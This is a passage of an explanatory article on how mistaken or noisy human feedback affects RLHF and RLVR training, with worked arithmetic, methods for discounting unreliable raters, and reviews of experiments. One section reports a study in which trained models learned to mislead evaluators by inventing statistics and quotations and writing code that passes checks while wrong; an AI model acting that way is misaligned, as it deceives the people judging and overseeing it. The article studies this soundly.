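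The penalty also doesn't help a user who neutrally asks for the capital of Pennsylvania, because that user hasn't expressed a belief for the model to agree with. To correct the reward, the developer would have to know that the raters were wrong about the capital, and could then simply correct the labels.

### What a label leaves out

In the usual training formula, each label records only which answer the rater chose. If seven of ten raters choose Philadelphia, the reward gap is 0.847 whether all ten are certain or nearly guessing. The formula uses the share of raters who prefer an answer as if it measured how much better the answer is.

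Researchers usually can't tell from a preference dataset what conditions its raters worked under. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that researchers typically see the prompt, the answers and the choice, often with a timestamp and sometimes with a rater identifier. The rater's workload, breaks and earlier tasks are usually missing. They suspect that stressful working conditions shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. Averaging would not remove such a shift, even if each rater worked alone. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but don't yet have data.

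A developer who recorded how sure each rater was could give confident labels more weight. This helps when the raters who are wrong tend to be guessing. If 80% of raters prefer Harrisburg and are 90% sure, and the rest prefer Philadelphia and are 60% sure, weighting labels by confidence raises the odds for Harrisburg from 4:1 to 6:1.

But on the misleading questions in Koriat's experiment, the students who were wrong were slightly more confident than those who were right (about 70% against 66%). If the Harrisburg raters were like this, weighting their ratings by confidence would increase the reward gap from 0.847 to 0.906 and, at β = 2, lower the model's accuracy from 62% to 60%.

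Developers could also train the reward model on the raters' probabilities. A rater who is 70% sure of Philadelphia would count as 0.7 of a vote for it and 0.3 of a vote for Harrisburg. With the same confidence figures, Philadelphia's share falls from 70% to 59%, and the reward gap shrinks to 0.37. Accuracy at β = 5 would be 58% instead of 11.5%. The error still grows with β, but much more slowly, because the training data now reflects the raters' doubts.

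This protection disappears when all raters are 100% sure, because their probabilities are then the same as their choices and the gap is 0.847 again. Using probabilities could also slow learning on questions where hesitant raters are right, so a developer would want to know whether raters are less sure on the questions they get wrong. Statistical methods for discounting mistaken raters are designed to extract more information from the labels than either simple rule does.

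### What the formulas assume

The Harrisburg figures are calculations, and real training will give different results. They assume that training finds the best possible policy for a given β. In practice, developers stop after a limited number of steps, and a model may not be able to represent that policy exactly. Accuracy would fall to 0.2% if training ran to completion, but a real model's accuracy might stay well above that.

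Keeping β small might avoid the problem, but it can make the model worse in other ways. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested different penalties on two models with 7 billion parameters. Weakening the penalty by raising β generally improved their scores on a chat benchmark, until the penalty became too weak. A developer who chooses β by such scores has a reason to raise it, and may not notice if the answers to a few factual questions get worse.

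The formulas also assume a fixed reward, but developers often collect new labels on the updated model's answers and train again. This gives raters another chance to notice a mistake. If they still believe that Philadelphia is the capital, though, several rounds of weak optimisation can lower accuracy as much as one strong round. A second round at β = 1, starting from the model the first round produced, will lower accuracy from 79% to 62%, the same level that a single round at β = 2 would produce.

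In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that people's preferences depend on what they believe the system can do, as well as on what is in front of them, and that changing those beliefs changed the preferences. In one of their examples, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who wrongly believes that the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road, and the trained car may then go over the edge.

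They also prove a limit on the harm in a simplified setting. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, the loss could be up to ten times the rater's mistake. The proof assumes that raters apply their beliefs without mistakes and that training follows every preference exactly.

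Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that each question is independent of the others. The formulas assume that the Philadelphia labels affect only answers about Pennsylvania, and that there are enough of them to reveal the 70–30 split. A real training set may contain just one comparison for a given question, so the reward model has to generalise from labels on other questions. It could then still favour Harrisburg, if raters were right about most other state capitals and it learned to favour accurate answers. But the mistake could also spread to other states. A reward model that learned to favour a state's largest city would score New York City above Albany, even if every rater who saw that question had got it right.

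## Statistical methods for discounting mistaken raters

When several raters label each question, a developer can give less weight to a rater who keeps disagreeing with everybody else, since that rater is probably less accurate. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic method for this in 1979, and several newer methods for preference training build on it.

### Estimating the answers and the error rates together

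Dawid and Skene's method estimates the right answers and each rater's accuracy together. It starts from a guess, then alternates between scoring the raters against the estimated answers and using those scores to weight their votes and re-estimate the answers. It repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, set out a version for preference labels. Each rater has a table of error rates, the *confusion matrix*, in which C(t, k) is how often that rater gives label k when the truth is t. Given these tables,

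probability that the truth is t ∝ how common t is × the product of every rater's C(t, label given)

The second calculation re-estimates the tables, counting an item that is 80% likely to be true as 0.8 of a true item and 0.2 of a false one.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each judge whether ten statements are true. They agree on five. Ann disagrees with the other two on one statement, Ben on two and Cara on two. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that half the statements are true and that each rater is equally accurate on true and false ones, so each needs only one accuracy figure. The first round goes like this:

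1. Treat the majority verdicts as correct for now. Ann matches nine of them, and Ben and Cara match eight each. Their odds of being right are therefore 9 to 1, 4 to 1 and 4 to 1.
2. Weigh each statement again. Where Ann is alone, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 for the majority against 9 for her, so the majority is 64% likely to be right. Where Ben or Cara is alone, the majority is 90% likely to be right.
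3. Score the raters again with these probabilities. Ann is now at 89%, and Ben and Cara have dropped to 76%.

By the fourth round, when Ann disagrees with the other two raters, she is more likely to be right than they are. The accuracy estimates eventually settle at 95% for Ann and 72% for each of the others, which makes her 72% likely to be right in such a disagreement. If the three raters err independently, weighting their votes by estimated accuracy works better than taking a simple majority.

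### What happens when two of the three share a mistake

Now suppose the ten statements are about state capitals, and Ann is right about all of them. Ben and Cara both assume that a state's largest city is its capital, so they get the same four statements wrong. Each also gets one more wrong, but not the same one, so the majority is wrong on four of the ten.

| Rater | Actual accuracy | First estimate | Final estimate |
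|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Ben | 50% | 90% | 89% |
| Cara | 50% | 90% | 89% |

The final estimates treat Ann's votes as coin tosses and so give them no weight. They rate each of the four false answers as 98% likely to be right.

The method assumes that, given the true answer, one rater's errors are unrelated to another's. Ben and Cara gave the same verdict on eight statements, so under that assumption the best explanation is that both are accurate. More raters with the same belief would make the false answers look even more certain. Checking how well the estimates fit the votes wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they fit well.

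This simplified version is also ambiguous, because it fits any set of votes equally well if we reverse every answer and replace each rater's accuracy with their error rate, so that 90% becomes 10%. Starting from the majority vote amounts to assuming that most raters are usually right.

### Asking raters to predict each other's answers

Under the "surprisingly popular" rule of Prelec, Seung and McCoy, each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give it. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

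The Philadelphia figures from Prelec and colleagues show how this works. A yes voter is 2/3 sure that Philadelphia is the capital, and knows that 20 in 21 people will vote yes if it is and 2 in 3 if it isn't. They should therefore expect a yes share of 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3, or about 86%. A no voter is 5/6 sure it isn't, and by the same calculation should expect a yes share of about 71%. Two thirds of the panel votes yes, so the average prediction is 81%.

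| Question | Actual yes votes | Average prediction | The rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | 67% | 81% | No (correct) |
| Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? | 67% | 42% | Yes (correct) |

The votes and confidence are identical on the two questions, but the predictions separate them.

In one experiment, people judged whether each state's most populous city was its capital, according to Risk Frontiers. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that, in the researchers' tests, the rule made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. The capitals test probably suits the rule unusually well, because the largest city isn't the capital in most states, so the same assumption repeatedly misleads people.

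The rule depends on informed people knowing what the uninformed believe. The podcast Data Skeptic points out that people who know Philadelphia isn't Pennsylvania's capital can imagine that many others think it is. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec describes a crowd in which some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups. This seems to fit the recently discovered counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, since a mathematician who has read about it probably also knows that many colleagues haven't.

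The assumption can fail if the informed people think their knowledge is common. In the Philadelphia example, if the people who voted no expected fewer than about 29% of people to vote yes, the average prediction would fall below 67% and the rule would pick the wrong answer. The rule also can't find the right answer if almost nobody in the crowd knows it.

Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, the rule works on a single question and needs no record of how each rater did before. But it needs a group of raters for that question, each of whom must make a prediction, so developers can't apply it to existing preference datasets that contain only choices.

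### Weighing raters during preference training

Huang, Zong and colleagues' method descends most directly from Dawid and Skene's. It sorts each comparison into "A is better", "B is better" or "tie", drops the ties, and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. On MultiPref, a public dataset with 10,461 comparisons and 227 raters, it classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary averaging. The method therefore discards many comparisons on which the raters were really divided.

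Models trained this way usually did somewhat better. One based on Llama 3 won 46.6% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 43.7% after ordinary training. Removing the labels that raters were least confident about gave 45.2%. That is some evidence that patterns of disagreement contain information that stated confidence doesn't. But with another base model, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training (77.1% against 78.2%).

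This method would still give full weight to a false belief that reliable raters share. It would be better to know which questions raters are likely to get wrong. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan adjust the Bradley-Terry formula to reflect how well a rater's feedback is likely to match what the rater would want if able to judge the answer properly. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

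This could help with the Harrisburg case. If the developer knows that raters are poor judges of state capitals, the reward model can be trained to learn little from those labels and more from labels on subjects the raters know. But the developer must first find out which subjects those are, and can't do so from the labels alone.

Some raters might be wrong so consistently that a developer could learn from them by doing the opposite. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater a trust value α and use

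probability that the rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (r(A) − r(B))))

Training follows a rater's labels when their trust value α is positive, ignores them when α is near zero, and reverses them when α is negative. It adjusts the trust values and the rewards at the same time.

This method also has the mirror-image problem, because reversing all the rewards and all the trust values leaves every probability unchanged. The researchers address this by starting all raters with equal trust and all rewards at zero, so that the majority sets the direction. In simulations with three reliable raters and one adversarial rater, who tended to prefer the worse option, the learned rewards pointed the right way in all 200 runs, but they pointed the wrong way in all 200 when three of the four raters were adversarial. Across every possible mix of ten raters, the method was right about 99% of the time when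 reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones.

Hosseini and colleagues worked with simulated raters and, in their larger experiments, trained simulated robots. Real raters who are wrong about Philadelphia are probably right about most other things. Each would earn a positive trust value, so their labels on Philadelphia would count like any others. A method that gives each rater a single trust value can't reverse one false belief while keeping the rest of that rater's judgments.

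### Training that allows for flipped labels

A different approach estimates the chance that each label is wrong. The method in Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, does this while the language model trains. For each label it calculates

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Here η is the rater's estimated reliability, and p is the probability, according to the model in training, that the rater chose the better answer. The label counts as w of a vote for the chosen answer and 1 − w of a vote for the other. After each batch of labels, η moves towards the average w of that rater's labels.

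Suppose a rater with η = 0.9 prefers Philadelphia. At the start of training p is 0.5, so w is 0.9 and the label counts almost fully. If training on other questions' labels has since led the model to favour accurate answers, p might be only 0.05. Then w is 0.32 and the label counts mostly for Harrisburg, so the method could correct for the rater's mistake.

It could equally well overrule the raters who are right. Suppose 70% of the labels on this question favour Philadelphia, and the raters' reliability stays at 0.9 because they are right about most other things. If the model learns only from these labels, p for Philadelphia will settle where

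0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.7

which gives p = 0.75. The method has explained some of the votes for Harrisburg as slips. Labels for Philadelphia now have a weight of 0.96, and labels for Harrisburg only 0.75. The reward gap in favour of the false answer grows from 0.847 to 1.10. In the earlier calculation with β = 2, this would lower the model's accuracy from 62% to 50%. A correction designed for independent errors can therefore make a shared error worse.

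Cao and colleagues added their method to DPO training and reported good results, but these measure general quality. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and measured how often each model won after adjusting for answer length.

| Training data and model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts, Mistral 7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
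| UltraFeedback prompts, Llama 3 8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref, Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiPref, Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The datasets in the first two rows don't identify who gave each label, so one reliability figure had to cover all the raters. The MultiPref results are more relevant here because the method could estimate each human rater's reliability separately.

The seven-point gain in the first row came from starting η at 0.9. Starting at 0.75 or 0.99 gave about 31%, a smaller improvement. The researchers compared these settings on the same benchmark they used for the main result, so part of the gain may come from choosing the best one. The improvement at the other settings still suggests that the method helps.

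They also tested the reliability estimates by adding errors to copies of a dataset, treating GPT-4o's labels as the correct answers. The estimates closely followed the true reliability. The researchers describe these errors only as synthetic noise, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when many raters share a mistaken belief. They acknowledge that if the model starts out badly misaligned, the method could assign high confidence to incorrect labels.

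Other methods change the formula for p slightly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that each comparison's label is flipped, instead of a reliability for each rater. If that probability is above one half, training can push the model towards the answer the rater rejected. This could in principle correct even a mistake that most raters share.

The software estimates the probability from the lengths of the answers, how predictable their wording is to the model, and how far apart their rewards are. None of these would show that Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital. Xu and colleagues also assume that noise usually comes from outside influences such as distraction, rather than errors in people's own judgment. The method would therefore treat a rater's sincere belief that Philadelphia is the capital as the true preference it tries to recover.

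Systematic errors are a known difficulty for this kind of training. In simulated control tasks, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* found that a leading noise-robust method did much worse in some cases when errors depended on features of the items. Nishimori (2026), in *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, proves that certain training formulas keep answers in the right order despite noisy labels. But any such guarantee depends on assumptions about the noise, which a shared false belief may not meet.

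### Cleaning the data with a committee of reward models

Developers can also remove or change suspicious labels before training. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public preference dataset, the annotation company and the researchers threw out about half the annotations. Agreement between raters on helpfulness reached 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But a filter that removes labels that disagree with the rest will raise agreement whether or not it improves accuracy, and it could remove the labels of someone like Ann.

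In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) audited the preference data that Anthropic released in 2022. They scored both answers in each comparison with eight reward models and counted how many models gave the higher score to the answer the human rater had chosen.

| Reward models that agreed with the rater | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | All |
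|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The committee showed little or no agreement with about 26% of the labels, but those labels were not necessarily all wrong. The researchers had three people relabel 40 comparisons from each of the four groups, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad". In many of the harmlessness comparisons, they judged both answers bad, so the original rater had no good choice.

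Clear mistakes were more common in comparisons where no reward model's preference matched the rater's. In one, someone asked what to buy their dog for Christmas. The original rater preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog what it needed over one that suggested a large dog bed and toys. The researchers attributed 64% of the label reversals by the new majority in this group to plain mislabelling.

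They then reversed the labels that no reward model agreed with, removed the harmlessness comparisons with low agreement, and kept the rest. GPT-4o judged that a model trained on the cleaned data beat or tied with one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. A separate reward model gave the cleaned-data model's answers an average score of 7.32, compared with 5.30 for the other model's. A model trained with every low- or no-agreement label reversed scored 7.40, so the more careful treatment of different kinds of error made no clear difference on that measure.

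The committee is less independent than it looks. Yeh and colleagues argue that outside reward models are less likely to reproduce the errors in Anthropic's data than models trained on it. But according to their appendix, five of the eight were trained partly on that dataset. If its raters shared a false belief, those five could have learned it, and the false label would then be among those with the most agreement. The audit would probably miss the errors that matter most here.

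The tests of the cleaned data have a related weakness. A model predicted 72% of the preferences in its test set when trained on the original data and 83% when trained on the cleaned data, but the second test set had been cleaned too. Removing or reversing labels that other models predict poorly will make the resulting set easier to predict. GPT-4o's preferences may also resemble those of the reward models, which would favour the cleaned data in the main comparison.

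Training two reward models side by side doesn't remove the problem. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), each model reviews the labels the other has selected for training, which should catch some labels that one model has learned by accident. But if both start from labels that mostly favour Philadelphia, both will tend to keep them.

The audit is still useful for choosing which labels to check. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking raters to recheck a label when every reward model disagrees with them, and assigning extra raters when the models are divided. A person with a reliable source could then decide whether the label is correct, which is safer than reversing it automatically.

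### What has to come from outside the ratings

All of these methods rely on something that the ordinary labels can't supply.

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | Raters whose errors are mostly independent and who are usually right |
| Surprisingly popular | A prediction from each rater, and informed people who know what others believe |
| Reliability on each item | Evidence about which questions raters can judge |
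| Trust, ignore or invert | More reliable raters than consistently mistaken ones |
| Allowing for flipped labels | A good estimate of where labels are wrong |
| Committee of reward models | Models that learned from better or different judgments |

A developer can get some of this evidence by hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each judge ten hidden statements about capitals, with as many misleading ones as before. Ann gets all ten right, and Ben and Cara each get five. The developer adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each score to avoid treating anyone as infallible. Ann's odds of being right are then 11 to 1, while Ben's and Cara's are even. Her answers on the four disputed statements are now each 92% likely to be right, so the developer has a reason to believe her even though the votes haven't changed.

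The result depends heavily on the choice of hidden questions. If they were all easy, everyone would score ten out of ten and have odds of 11 to 1. Ben and Cara together would then outweigh Ann by 121 to 11, and the method would give the false answer a 92% probability.

Ten questions are also too few to judge a large workforce. Someone guessing on ten true-or-false statements has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right, so roughly 11 out of 200 guessers would look like good raters. With 40 questions, the chance of scoring at least 80% by guessing is below one in a thousand. The developer also needs a separate score for each subject, since a rater who knows state capitals may know nothing about drug interactions.

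Known answers can guide the weights on labels as well as on raters. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) adjusts how much each preference label counts so that the reward model performs best on a separate validation set. This adds new information only if somebody labelled the validation set more carefully than the training data. If the same raters labelled both, the weights that score best on the validation set will be the ones that reproduce their mistakes.

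Past errors may be the best source of hidden questions. When a specialist overturns a majority verdict, the developer has a question known to mislead raters and a reliable answer to it.

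## Experiments that train models on mistaken feedback

The training formulas simplify a lot, so researchers have also trained real models on mistaken feedback to see what happens.

The results can be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer trains a model on labels from raters who believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The model might learn the false fact, in which case it should also name the wrong river when asked which one runs past the state capitol. It might learn only to give answers these raters accept, and still name the right river. Or the labels might make no difference, because the rest of its training so strongly supports Harrisburg. Experimenters rarely ask follow-up questions like the one about the river. Most score the model on separate questions with known answers, which shows whether training damaged a skill but not how the model would now answer the mislabelled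 questions.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In the best-known experiment with human judges, from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), one model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and another wrote short programs. Both had about 7 billion parameters.

For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and the other on people's judgments of arguments about these stories. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

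Then 35 freelancers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
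| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise comes from more persuasive mistakes. The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations that evaluators believed, and it contradicted itself less often in its arguments. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that could pass every test an evaluator tried and still be wrong.

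Evaluators also became surer of their mistakes. On reading questions, they more often gave wrong answers a 100% chance of being correct. On programming questions, the increase was mostly in ratings of 75%. The programming figures need some caution because the pay scheme rewarded exaggerated confidence. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 and $2. Someone with an even chance of being right would therefore expect $5 for claiming certainty and $3 for claiming 75%. But the payments were the same before and after training, so they can't easily explain the increase.

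### What the code review found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found serious problems. They had wanted to build on the experiment, but noticed that their trained models answered with the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The training software had cut each story to its first few hundred words. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, not the story. So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. Training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

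They then reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Under roughly the original conditions, it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, the model learned little beyond guessing. But accuracy still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern depended partly on the choice of model.

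The original researchers defend their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the review. They say that cutting long inputs is common outside the largest labs, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check long sources. The second point reasonably describes some rating work, but it is a weaker defence of the paper, which presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention that either model lacked the story.

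Human evaluators who had the whole story approved many more wrong answers after training, so arguments that a model develops against a judge who can't check facts can also fool people who can check them. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens when developers give the model and the judge enough information. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so the 28% of answers that their corrected model got wrong could still be more persuasive than before.

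The programming result is more reliable. The software cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The reviewers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, though they haven't rerun that experiment.

Neither experiment tested whether a model adopts its raters' false beliefs. The reading model learned to sound right to the judge, but it had no consistent false fact to learn, because the correct option varied and the model mostly picked the same letter.

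### Flipping labels and rewards at random

A more direct method is to corrupt the feedback on purpose, as Gao, Alon and Metzler did with preference labels in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). In some cases, raising the share of flipped labels by 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate by 30 points. Random errors can therefore do considerable damage in practice, even though in theory enough labels would average them out. But we can't tell from a win rate whether the model's answers became less accurate.

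Most recent work of this kind uses mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. The method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a program that compares each answer with an answer key or runs tests on it. People write many of the keys and tests, so the feedback can still contain their mistakes.

A popular version has the model answer each question several times and scores each answer as

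(reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Suppose a key wrongly lists Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania, and the model answers Harrisburg seven times and Philadelphia once. Philadelphia scores about +2.65 and each Harrisburg answer about −0.38, so training pushes the model towards the mistake. If all eight answers are Harrisburg, they all earn zero reward and the question has no effect. A model that names Philadelphia 10% of the time has a 57% chance of doing so at least once in eight attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is 0.8%. The error in the key therefore rarely affects a model that is nearly always right.

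Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. When mistakes are random, theory predicts that the speed of learning depends on

J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected

If a checker rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. The difference, J, is 0.6, so the model should still learn, but more slowly. If J is 0, it should learn nothing, and if J is negative, it should get worse.

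Some models improve even when a surprising amount of the feedback is wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right ones 0. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, collapsed when researchers reversed only 30%, although J was still 0.4.

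The effect of errors also depends on whether they apply to whole questions or single answers. In a programming experiment, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of answer groups made little difference, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The scoring formula may explain the difference. When every answer in a group is right, reversing all the rewards leaves them equal, so the reversal has no effect. Reversing only one trains the model to treat that correct answer as worse than the others.

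In these studies, the surviving models did well on new questions, so they mostly ignored the errors, as far as the tests could show. But reversed rewards are an unusual kind of mistake because they favour every wrong answer equally, whereas a rater who wrongly believes the answer is Philadelphia favours only that one.

### Improving on random or wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025) that a model could improve at mathematics even when the rewards had nothing to do with the right answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Before this training, it got 49.4% of MATH-500 right.

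| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The original model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 points |
| One particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 points |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 points |

The wrong answers in the third row were the original model's most common answer to each question, kept only if the answer key marked it wrong. Training therefore rewarded the model for repeating its own mistakes, but it still got better at other questions.

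This didn't work for most other models. Versions of Llama and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed about the same or got worse with random or wrong rewards. Even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were written after the model's training data was collected. The weaker rewards changed accuracy on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

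Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often reasons by writing Python code, which it can't run. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. The increase in code can explain only part of the improvement in accuracy. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, writing code in every answer would have raised overall accuracy to 60.9%, but training on coin tosses raised it to 70.8%.

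### Why some models improved

In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to *clipping*, a rule that limits how far one training step can change the probability of each word. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a word at 0.85, the cap would be 1.02, which is above the highest possible probability, so the limit never stops it from rising. Even random rewards can therefore strengthen habits the model already has. Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that such gains may not reflect a real improvement in ability.

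Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, Qwen couldn't complete any of the problems. Its training data almost certainly included many MATH-500 problems, so random rewards might only have made it better at retrieving memorised answers.

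To test this, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers brought no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. This is good evidence for memorisation, but the comparison with Shao and colleagues' experiments is imperfect. Unlike Shao and colleagues, the researchers gave partial credit for close answers, because long decimals are hard to match exactly. Long sums are also quite different from competition problems.

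Part of the gain may reflect a starting score that was measured too low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the original Qwen model scored much higher without the standard chat format, and that much of the improvement from training only brought it up to that level. Similarly, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that the starting scores in several papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, differed from official or standardised results.

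Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both main explanations. They calculate that clipping has too small an effect to teach a model anything useful, although it makes the model's answers less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. Memorisation is a poor explanation for the Llama result because Llama could complete so few of the problems. But their experiments also rely mainly on MATH-500, and they cite another group that found no consistent improvement from random rewards.

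*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account by identifying layers in the model that appear to switch it from reasoning to recall. However, it treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked test questions, so it would also count a question the model had learned to solve as memorised.

Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved. Whichever explanation is right, the model didn't learn mathematics from the random rewards, because they contained no information about it. Developers should still worry about mistaken raters after these experiments, and they have good reason to test on questions the model can't have seen.

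### When the wrong answers are really wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of the supposedly wrong answers in the data from Shao and colleagues were right. In a first sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and sometimes the checking software failed to match the same answer in a different format. After checking the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, other software and some manual review, they removed 16.4% of it.

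Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 when trained only on the remaining wrong answers than when trained on correct ones, compared with a 5-point difference in the original study. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answers in a box. Averaged over several tests, the loss in score grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

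The paper's title slightly overstates this result. The model trained on wrong answers still slightly outperformed the original model when each had one attempt at a question. When each had several attempts, the trained model solved fewer problems, trailing the original by up to 6.1 points, so training seems to have made its answers more uniform without teaching it to solve anything new.

This experiment also gives some evidence about whether the model learned the false answers themselves. During training it earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than a model earned on the correct ones, so it was reproducing them very often. The wrong answers were Qwen's own mistakes to begin with, which makes this less surprising. Zhu and Kang describe a loop in which training rewards the model for errors it already tends to make and discourages other answers. Something similar could happen when raters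 share a misconception that the model has picked up from human text.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used much the same kind of error, replacing correct answers with the model's most common wrong one. Qwen's performance held up well in mathematics and science, even with 70% of the answers replaced. It declined at 50% on graph problems, as Llama's did in mathematics and science. Llama memorised the training answers most readily and was harmed most by the mistakes in them. It learned the wrong mathematics answers almost as fast as the right ones, and its performance on new questions suffered.

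The two papers differ on whether a small share of errors is safe. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that most results stayed close to normal with up to 30% of the answers replaced, while Zhu and Kang found no safe level. Part of the difference may be wording, because a loss of 1.5 points could reasonably count as close to normal.

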